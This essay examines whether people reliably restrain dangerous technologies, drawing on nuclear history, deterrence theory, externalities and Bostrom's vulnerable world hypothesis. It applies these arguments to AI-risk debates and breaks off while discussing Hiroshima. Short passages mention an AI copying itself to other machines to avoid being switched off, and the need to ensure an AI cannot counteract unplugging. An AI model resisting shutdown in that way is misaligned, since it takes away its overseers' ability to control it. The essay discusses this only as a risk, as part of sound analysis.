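# Do people reliably restrain the technologies that could destroy them? The historical record

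## What is claimed, by whom, and what would test it

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some governments have owned weapons that could kill a large part of the human population, and people have disagreed ever since about how dangerous this is. Some of those who worry least argue that people want to live, so they do not build or use tools in ways that endanger their own survival, and will keep potentially lethal technologies in check. This argument has come up often in recent disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), but the evidence for and against it is mainly historical. Most of that evidence concerns nuclear weapons, which no state has exploded in war since August 1945. The rest concerns chemical and biological weapons, harmful commercial products, and inventions that somebody decided to hold back.

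The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. No such catastrophe has happened, but how strong that is as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### Two claims and a bare fact

The boldest version of the argument is that people use every technology they choose to build only in ways that serve human survival. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

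The reliability claim is weaker. It is that people nearly always restrain a tool once it threatens their survival, so a single failure does not refute it. Testing it requires counting the occasions when a tool threatened the people who held it but they still had some reason to use it, and then counting how often they held back. A critic can defeat the claim by finding enough failures, or by showing that something other than restraint produced the successes. Even a high rate of restraint may not be enough for a tool that has to go wrong only once. If people have a 99 percent chance of holding back on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance that they hold back on all of 100 occasions is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

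Nobody disputes that humanity has survived so far, but this is compatible with both claims being false, since reckless people who get lucky also survive. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, still used it as an argument in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), where he cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as one reason to expect that people have time to make AI safe. But any prediction of human extinction that people can look back on must have failed, because only survivors can look back (the survivorship effect). Shermer's other reason, that AI had developed gradually, does not have this weakness.

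### Whose survival, and at which step

On 6 August 1945 a United States aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima and killed tens of thousands of people. Whether this refutes the universal claim depends on whose survival the claim is about. If it is about the people of the city, the bombing plainly refutes it. If it is about the United States, the bombing does not refute it and can count as prudent use, because Japan had no such weapon to answer with and the United States put its own survival at little risk. If it is about the human species, the bombing does not test it, because the few bombs then in existence could not have ended humanity. Arguments about existential catastrophe need the species reading, and on that reading the record holds far fewer real tests than a list of wars and weapons would suggest.

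The deaths at Hiroshima are an extreme case of what economists call an external cost, which is harm to people other than the one who decided to act. The decider's wish to survive gives no direct reason to avoid such harm. Commercial decisions can also harm others in this way. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worries about AI, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) points to oil companies that dismissed the link between fossil fuels and climate change although they knew better. He worries that AI developers have a similar conflict of interest.

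It also matters at which step restraint occurs. People invent a technology, produce it in quantity, deploy it where somebody could use it at short notice, and then either use it or don't. Restraint is a decision not to build, deploy or use a technology that one could have used and had some reason to use, so it can come early or late. It came late with nuclear weapons. Several governments invented or copied the bomb, produced and deployed it, and since August 1945 have refrained only from detonating it against an enemy.

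Some optimists want restraint to come after a technology is invented. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired its parent company Alphabet, said in 2018 that nobody would refuse to invent the telephone because evil people might misuse it. According to 9to5Google, he said one would build it and then look for a way to police the misuse. That approach is sensible for telephones, but it assumes that the first misuse will leave society able to police the technology.

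### Why a disaster might not happen

Restraint is only one possible reason a disaster doesn't happen. Another is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit them. The weapon may also have been of little use, or people may have been lucky. To assess the role of luck, historians look for close calls, events in which nuclear use or detonation became more likely than usual but did not happen.

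| Explanation | Why nothing happened | Evidence that would favour it | When it would stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Someone could have used the weapon, had a reason to, and decided against it | Records of leaders turning down a use that promised a gain and carried no threat of retaliation | When leaders no longer share the scruple or judgement behind the decision |
| Deterrence | A rival's threat made the attack a bad bargain | Leaders who cite the expected reply, or who attack only those who cannot reply | When the target cannot retaliate, the attacker does not care, or an accident starts the attack |
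| Lack of usefulness | The weapon would not have done the job, or another would have done it better | Military staffs that rate the weapon poorly in private | When someone improves the weapon or finds a task that suits it |
| Luck | Events moved towards use, and something that nobody had planned stopped them | Close calls in which a small change would have altered the outcome | At any time |

Several of these can be true of one case. People often count deterrence as restraint, because a deterred leader also holds back. But that leader's restraint depends on somebody else's weapons, so we learn little from it about what the same leader would do with a monopoly. The purest form of restraint would be a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable, not merely unwise. If historians could show that such a belief was the main reason nuclear weapons have not been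 used in war since 1945, the reliability claim would be considerably stronger. Those decades of non-use would be no evidence for the claim if the main reason was luck.

It is also possible that a danger people have only forecast was never real. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the example of the "Y2K bug" in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Programmers had stored years as two digits, experts warned that computers would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Almost nothing went wrong. The repairers took the credit, but Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared had no trouble either, and he concludes that the threat had been close to imaginary. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* disputes this. It quotes Paul Saffo's complaint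 that "you never get credit for the disasters you avert" and cites a *New York Times* report that found some of the concerns legitimate.

Pinker is right to compare those who took precautions with those who took none, whether or not he is correct about the bug. Nobody can make the same comparison for nuclear war between great powers, because we can't observe a world in which governments kept the weapons but took no precautions.

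### What the optimists say

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, another extract from the 2018 book, Pinker grants that one can always imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always switched on and tamper-proof. His answer, "Don't build one," is his best-known line on the subject. He then considers a subtler worry, that a powerful AI given a harmless goal will pursue it so literally that it causes a disaster, such as flooding a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker thinks this scenario refutes itself, because it requires designers brilliant enough to build an omnipotent machine but foolish enough to give it control "without testing how it works". He says engineers develop a technology in increments, test it before putting it to work and keep adjusting it for safety.

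There are two separate assumptions here, one about motives and one about knowledge. The first is that people will not knowingly build something that would destroy them. The second is that if they are about to do so by mistake, testing will reveal the danger in time.

Pinker is less confident about nuclear weapons. He reports that the world has cut its nuclear arsenal by 85 percent and that it survived Stalin, Mao and the brinkmanship of the Cold War. But he calls nuclear war and climate change "unsolved" though "solvable", and in the companion essay he says both threats are "real and nowhere near being solved". He thinks cutting the arsenal to zero will take enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure and will, and he says he can give no assurance against a cataclysm. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the universal claim to him. On nuclear weapons he claims only that people can solve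 the problem if they work at it, which is much weaker than even the reliability claim.

His own example also fits poorly with "Don't build one", because governments did build nuclear weapons, knowing what they were for. The 85 percent cut is real restraint, but it came after the weapons were built, and it doesn't explain why nobody fired them when the stockpiles were largest.

Pinker's critics mainly dispute the assumption about knowledge. They say that people can produce a dangerous system without intending to, and that advice not to build one helps only a builder who can recognise it beforehand. Yampolskiy lists mistakes in design, programming, training data and the safety mechanisms themselves among the routes to a dangerous AI. However, he puts more weight on an objection to the assumption about motives, which is that someone may build a malevolent system on purpose. He writes that one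 may be able to argue away any particular accident, but that nothing seems able to stop a person who wants the harm. That claim is too strong, because the attempt might fail. Still, the possibility that someone might try is a problem for any argument based on what people in general want.

Schmidt's argument relies on people noticing the danger. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could end mankind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply to these warnings at a conference in Stockholm: "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He said that a race between humans switching machines off and an AI copying itself to other machines was the plot of a movie. *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers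 Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016) reports that he had similarly dismissed the idea of machine takeovers in March 2016.

Schmidt also appealed to history in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, an article with the roboticist Sebastian Thrun (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). They recalled that people once thought the Kodak camera would destroy art and electricity was too dangerous to use, and that these fears subsided once millions of people had the technology in their hands. They were sure that no researcher wants a part in a science-fiction dystopia. The examples are weak evidence for the reliability claim, which is about tools that threaten their users' survival, because neither the camera nor the electric light ever threatened humanity's survival. Schmidt and Thrun did call doomsday scenarios worth "thoughtful consideration", and they mentioned with approval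 Google's research on ways to interrupt an AI system, which would have little point if noticing the danger were enough to avert it.

By December 2024, eight years after predicting in Stockholm that people would switch the AI off, Schmidt was urging them to consider it. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He added that people must make sure the AI cannot counteract the attempt, which acknowledges that unplugging it might not work.

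### LeCun on countermeasures

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led AI research at Meta when he gave the interviews described here, comes closest of the three to stating the reliability claim. He told the BBC in 2023, according to Digital Trends, that an advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build" it. He likes to compare AI with aircraft. He says in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first, untested transatlantic jet, and that airliners needed decades of fine tuning to become as safe as they are now.

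LeCun made his historical argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), in a discussion of AI systems built to manipulate people. He expected everyone to have an AI assistant that would screen out such attempts as a spam filter screens out junk mail. Fridman asked whether that meant a race in which nobody gets far ahead. LeCun answered that this is the history of the world, and that wherever there is progress "there is a countermeasure and it's a cat and mouse game".

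Fridman mostly agreed, but objected that nuclear weapons were so powerful that it mattered who got them first. LeCun replied that AI would not arrive as a single event, that progress would be continuous, and that any breakthrough would spread quickly through the industry. That may be a good reason to think AI differs from the bomb, but it does not defend his generalisation about history. The rule still has an exception where failure would have done the most harm, because states responded to nuclear weapons mainly by building more of them, and a matching arsenal can deter an attack but not stop one.

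LeCun also assumes throughout that mistakes will be survivable. He told Fridman that guardrails will sometimes be wrong and that engineers will then correct them, and he called it ridiculous to think that getting one slightly wrong means death. Engineers made turbojets reliable that way, over decades in which they could study what had failed.

### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how far such disputes depend on history, forecasts or values. They took episodes 1 to 493 of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026 (two were unavailable), and had language models summarise what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, working independently, then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their results and settled the final version. Each premise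 was labelled as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models added unstated premises where the argument needed them.

This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. One guest could supply several conclusions, so these figures are not a poll of experts.

The researchers next paired every optimistic conclusion on existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82 percent. For these pairs, the researchers looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 percent of the roots, compared with 28.6 percent of the premises, and forecasts made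 up 25.7 percent, compared with 10.7 percent. Plain facts made up only 19.0 percent of the roots, though they were 38.6 percent of the premises. Value judgements accounted for 11.1 percent of the roots. On this evidence, optimists and pessimists mostly agree about which outcomes would be terrible and disagree about what causes what and what is likely to happen.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the step after extraction, which used the models to identify where two speakers conflict.

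One of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues print in full is LeCun and Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy had told Fridman that permanent control of a superintelligent machine is as impossible as perpetual motion. The models found three root disagreements between the two men. The first is a forecast about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is about cause and effect, specifically whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one. The third is historical, and the study classes it as a dispute about fact. LeCun holds that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy does not deny that people recover from ordinary failures, and he gives cybersecurity as an example, but he holds that this pattern is no guide to harms that allow no second chance.

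The study's account of LeCun's premise matches the transcript, with one omission. The models had instructions to leave out Fridman's side of each conversation, so the comparison lacks his nuclear objection, which bears directly on this premise. LeCun does discuss weapons of mass destruction elsewhere in the interview. The study lists among his premises that even states refrain from using biological weapons, because they could not easily protect their own populations and because international agreements ban them. The first reason makes the weapons less useful, while respect for a ban is closer to restraint, and neither is a countermeasure. If LeCun is right about biological weapons, people have been safe from them so far because governments chose not to use them, and a government with a vaccine for its own population would have one less reason to make that choice.

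## Why a wish to survive may or may not restrain use

Most people who control dangerous technologies want to live. That wish makes them careful about some risks but has almost no effect on others. Since the 1950s, economists, political scientists and philosophers have tried to work out which risks it affects. Their arguments suggest where restraint should appear or fail in the historical record.

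### Fear of retaliation

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best theoretical case for restraint in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that war would become less likely if nuclear weapons spread slowly to more countries. His reason was that governments are careless about wars they expect to do them little harm and careful about wars they expect to be ruinous. In 1853 and 1854, for example, Britain and France expected to beat Russia easily, and they blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information. A government entering a conventional war doesn't know whether it will win, but it knows that its suffering will be limited. If the enemy has nuclear weapons, it doesn't know whether its country will survive, and Waltz saw no reason for a government to fight when it can't win much and might lose everything.

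Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons make it harder to miscalculate. To predict the result of a conventional war, a leader has to judge armies, allies and morale, and often judges them wrongly. A leader who faces nuclear retaliation needs to know only that some warheads would get through. Whether they would destroy two cities or ten hardly affects the decision. The leader does not have to be wise or kind, either. Waltz pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both became cautious when foreign governments threatened their hold on power. "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," he wrote. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he later added the example of China, which he thought behaved cautiously abroad even during the upheaval of its Cultural Revolution.

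The table shows how this works for two states, A and B, that each decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. Defeating the other without retaliation scores 10, and suffering nuclear devastation scores −1,000. These numbers are only for illustration. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

| What they do | If each side's weapons could survive an attack | If neither side's weapons could survive an attack |
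|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Only A attacks | −1000 / −1000 | +10 / −1000 |
| Only B attacks | −1000 / −1000 | −1000 / +10 |
| Both attack | −1000 / −1000 | −500 / −500 |

When the weapons could survive an attack, A can never gain by attacking, and attacking while B holds back leaves A 1,000 worse off. The same is true for B, so two leaders who care only about themselves will both hold back.

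When the weapons cannot survive an attack, A does better by attacking, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 instead of 0. If B attacks, A loses 500 instead of 1,000, because A's own attack destroys some of B's weapons before B can fire them. B reasons the same way, so both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. These leaders want to survive as much as those with protected weapons do, but here that wish makes them attack. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a version of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asking whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still fall victim to it because each fears what the other fears.

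Restraint of this kind therefore depends on what the weapons can do. Waltz listed three requirements for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, it must not need to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be impossible to set off by accident or without authority. He thought new nuclear states could meet all three, since warheads are small and easy to hide and an attacker could rarely be sure of destroying every one. He noted that in 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

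However, the superpowers did not begin the nuclear age in this position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nuclear strategists commonly believe both sides had reasonably secure retaliatory forces only by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans relied much more on striking first in a crisis. Waltz's theory therefore explains the later decades of the Cold War better than the earlier ones.

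It also explains deterrence better than it explains restraint. Waltz observed that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a world where two or more states possessed them. He thought attacking a country without them would still be risky because another nuclear power might respond. But that possibility is a weaker deterrent than the victim's own missiles. He also wrote that the use of nuclear weapons was unlikely but "always possible", and that if weaker states used them "the world will not end".

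Waltz's best-known opponent, the political scientist Scott Sagan, doubts that new nuclear states will meet Waltz's requirements. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which the two men debate the question, Sagan argues that such states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is slightly unfair to Waltz, who allowed for failures but expected them to stay small. The objection has force if a failure could grow into a war between great powers.

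### Taking risks on purpose

The leaders in the table can only attack or hold back. In a real crisis, leaders can also raise the risk of war without deciding to start one. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained why a leader who badly wants to avoid war might still do this on purpose.

Schelling used the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat, because both would drown. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the second has a good reason to row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The person making it doesn't have to choose disaster, only to start something that could lead to it and that neither side fully controls. He similarly defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war. He pictured the brink as a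 slope that grows steeper, where a climber may slip despite every effort and drag down the rival roped to him.

The chance element comes from the way governments work. Schelling mentioned false alarms, panic, faulty communication and officials who act on delegated authority. Even a calm and responsible government may decide differently depending on who happens to be in the room. A limited military move can therefore put pressure on an opponent even if it has little hope of winning locally. Schelling thought that the United States succeeded when it sent troops to Lebanon in 1958 because doing so was risky, though he did not try to prove this.

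Suppose that winning a crisis is worth 10 to a leader and mutual ruin costs 1,000, as before. The opponent will give way if the leader creates a risk of ruin *p*. The leader then wins with probability 1 − *p* and meets disaster with probability *p*, so the average result is

10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below 10/1010, or about 0.99 percent. A leader who judges by average results therefore gains by accepting any risk of ruin below that level, even if that leader wants to live and has estimated the danger perfectly.

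Small risks add up when leaders take them repeatedly. If thirty crises each carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. Each crisis may involve a different leader, so perhaps nobody ever has to decide whether to accept the 26 percent risk. Getting through a crisis safely also teaches leaders little about the danger. Schelling noted that if the Russians provoked a crisis and no war followed, they would have little reason to think they had overestimated the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

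The 1 percent is the most risk such a leader would accept, and a sensible leader might choose less. In Schelling's analysis, the best threat is the smallest one that makes the other side comply. If a risk of 0.1 percent were enough, thirty crises would carry a total risk of only about 3 percent. But the opponent may stand firm, hoping the leader will back down, and Schelling acknowledged that the two sides may then have to fight out a "war of nerves". The risk then keeps growing until one of them gives in.

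Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time do have a reason to show restraint now. If mutual restraint is worth 1 a year to each government, a victory worth 10 leaves the winner worse off if it ends that restraint for the next twenty years. Rivals can also write their limits into treaties. Schelling would have had some sympathy with this argument, since he thought that most conflicts are bargaining situations and that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that ruins both. He also noted that people had begun to consider arms control as a way of making deterrence safer. But a leader who may lose office next month has little reason to give weight to the next twenty years, and a promise of future cooperation can't stop a crisis that is already out of control.

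### When other people bear the harm

In the crisis example, the loss of 1,000 includes only what the leader cares about. If a nuclear war would also do enough damage elsewhere to bring the total loss to 100,000, the highest risk worth taking for a gain of 10 would be about 0.01 percent. The leader would be willing to accept a risk about a hundred times too high, because most of the loss would be an external cost.

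The same thing can happen in ordinary business. For example, a company owner could make $10 million by selling a product that causes $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over ten million people, including the owner. The owner's share of the harm is $100, so the owner comes out $9,999,900 ahead, while society as a whole loses $990 million. In general, the owner will sell whenever the profit is larger than the owner's share of the harm, however large the total harm is.

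This is still true when the harm is death. Suppose the product gives each of the ten million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. It will kill about a thousand of them, but the owner's risk is only 1 in 10,000, and plenty of people would accept that risk for $10 million.

Bostrom extends this to the whole of civilisation. He imagines an action that almost anyone could take to save a small fraction of a year's income, but that would devastate civilisation if half the world's population took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to tempt that many people. That number is a guess, but his point does not depend on it, since each person's contribution to the disaster would be tiny.

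The usual remedy is to make the people who cause harm pay for it. If a court could charge the owner for all $1 billion of harm, the product would no longer be worth selling. This works less well for rare disasters. A product might earn $10 million but have a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an average of $100 million. If the company selling it is worth only $50 million, it can't pay more than that, so its average liability is $500,000 and it still makes money by selling. Liability couldn't be enforced at all after an existential catastrophe, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

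Governments can address this by charging for the risk in advance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses the standard proposal from economics, a tax on technologies that harm outsiders. He argues that current markets supply too little safety, since safety is largely a public good, and that relying on altruism to make up the difference would be unwise. But he also thinks it is hard to tax harm that has not happened yet. A regulator can measure pollution from a chimney but has to guess the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and the companies that know most about that risk have a reason to understate it.

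### When one actor is enough

People can also do great harm with no selfish motive. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the twenty most technologically advanced countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each honestly considers whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide it would not, but one decides it would and goes ahead, so the planet cools anyway.

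They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If an action is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If twenty actors each have a 5 percent chance of making the mistake, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will, so the group will probably do the harmful thing. Fewer actors are enough when the question is harder. In one of the paper's examples, each actor goes wrong about 16 percent of the time, and four actors bring the chance to about a half.

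The clearest historical case that Bostrom and colleagues give is small in scale. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released imported rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and confided in colleagues, which by their account prompted the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The paper leaves open whether his decision was a mistake, but his case shows how easily fear of a rival can end one person's restraint.

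The 64 percent figure assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same advisers and data, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if their judgments always matched, the chance of anyone going ahead would be only 5 percent. Real governments and laboratories are presumably somewhere in between. But the model also leaves out greed and rivalry, which would make each actor more likely to proceed.

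Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Actors can share their evidence before anyone acts, or defer to the group's judgement. Failing that, each can discount its own optimism, as careful bidders at an auction do because the winner is often the person who overestimated most. A treaty that required joint consent would serve the same purpose more formally, but one country could then block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and illustrate it with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

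*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the three philosophers concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a serious objection to following that advice for every new idea, because people can usually undo a bad one, but it has much less force for the few actions that nobody could reverse.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what would happen if people faced these problems with a much more dangerous invention. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

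Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment about "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large organisation can produce. But suppose that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could shut down physics departments, but some of the banned physicists would work out the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant surveillance and summary executions. He concludes that we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out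 to be hard to make.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary widely. Most people care a good deal about money, power and comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe.

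He distinguishes four ways in which it could happen:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why the wish to survive doesn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people among the many who could act don't care whether they survive |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply | Striking first looks like the best way to survive |
| Type 2b | Much worse global warming | Each person gains and contributes only a tiny part of the harm |
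| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the danger |

For the last type, he gives a real case that comes close. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, American scientists expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they had also calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and luckily they got that calculation right.

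Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He is much more definite about the past, and says that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care or wisdom. The thought experiment shows that restraint would have failed if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. It does not establish his claim about luck, because it does not show how much restraint mattered in the actual world, where they were hard to make.

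Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but also considers a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make their destruction nearly inevitable. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and now has doubts. To show how a civilisation could be wrong about what kind of world it lives in, he imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire is practically unknown there. But if the inhabitants learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a magnesium fire hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, and it would spread across the planet. Until they understood the chemistry, they would have had no such disaster and would have no reason to worry about one.

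This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a long run of survival proves the next invention safe, but it doesn't show how likely a dangerous one is. Nielsen does have some evidence from nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of them, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would need only about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. If Taylor was right, the difficulty of getting plutonium is cities' main protection against home-made nuclear bombs.

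The most natural reply is that people learn from small disasters before they face a large one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on the dangers of artificial superintelligence, calls a version of this the best sceptical response. On this view, societies mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they come up, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen agrees that this has usually worked, but he worries that it takes time and that a technology can sometimes advance faster than institutions can respond. Even William Leahy, a senior American admiral who knew explosives well, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

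Warnings can also come too late or not at all. People in the "easy nukes" world would get many warnings, but only after the knowledge of how to make the weapons had spread everywhere, and people on the magnesium planet would get none.

### What the record should look like

If these arguments are right, restraint should be strongest where the harm is quick, visible and falls on the user. It should be weaker where the harm is slow, hard to trace or borne by other people, unless somebody holds the users accountable. It should also be more reliable where only a few actors can use the technology, since each additional actor could make a mistake or have a bad motive.

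Some findings would count against particular theories. Waltz's theory implies that leaders have a strong reason not to attack a nuclear power and a weaker one not to attack a country that can't retaliate. If leaders have turned down nuclear attacks that would have been useful against countries that couldn't retaliate, fear of retaliation probably wasn't the whole reason. If Schelling is right, the records of crises should show some leaders knowingly raising the danger to get their way, as well as others trying to reduce it.

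Nuclear weapons cause quick and obvious harm that may also reach the attacker, and very few people can order their use. If leaders have been restrained, it is hard to tell from this case alone which of these features made the difference. Leaded petrol is a useful comparison because it differs on nearly every point. It harmed people slowly, and most of those people had no say in selling it.

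## Decisions about nuclear weapons since 1945

Governments have decided many times what to do with nuclear weapons, and historians can now read the minutes of some of those discussions. The earliest decision came before anyone had a bomb, and it is one of the few cases in which the people in charge asked directly whether a weapon might end humanity.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023).

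Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the answer in a secret report, which dealt mainly with nitrogen because air is mostly nitrogen. They compared the energy that nitrogen nuclei would release by reacting with one another with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction at every encounter. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

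"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose. It called this disquieting, although only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced the worst temperatures. The paper concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that more work was highly desirable.

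Accounts differ on the report's date. Hackaday places it about six months before the first atomic test in July 1945, while Inside Science dates it to 1946. If the later date is right, the people who approved the test relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

It is also unclear how much risk they would accept. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, was alarmed when he first heard of the problem. He later told the writer Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck reported in 1959 that he had set a limit of about three chances in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought there had been no such chance. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said that Konopinski had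 shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

If Buck was right, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting anyone born later. Almost none of those people knew that a few scientists were accepting the risk for them. It is also hard to see how a calculation with unmeasured inputs could have supported such a small number. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a serious error in their own calculation. Still, the physicists of the 1940s did what Pinker expects of engineers: they noticed a possible catastrophe before they could cause it, and they made their assumptions as unfavourable as they could.

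### Two bombs on cities

Nobody gave comparable attention to whether to use the bomb on Japan. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a study of American decisions from 1945 to 1991, Tannenwald (1999) calls that choice almost a "nondecision". Officials had long assumed that they would use the weapon when it was ready. Allied bombers had already burned down large parts of German and Japanese cities, so the few people with moral doubts had to explain why this bomb was different. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive.

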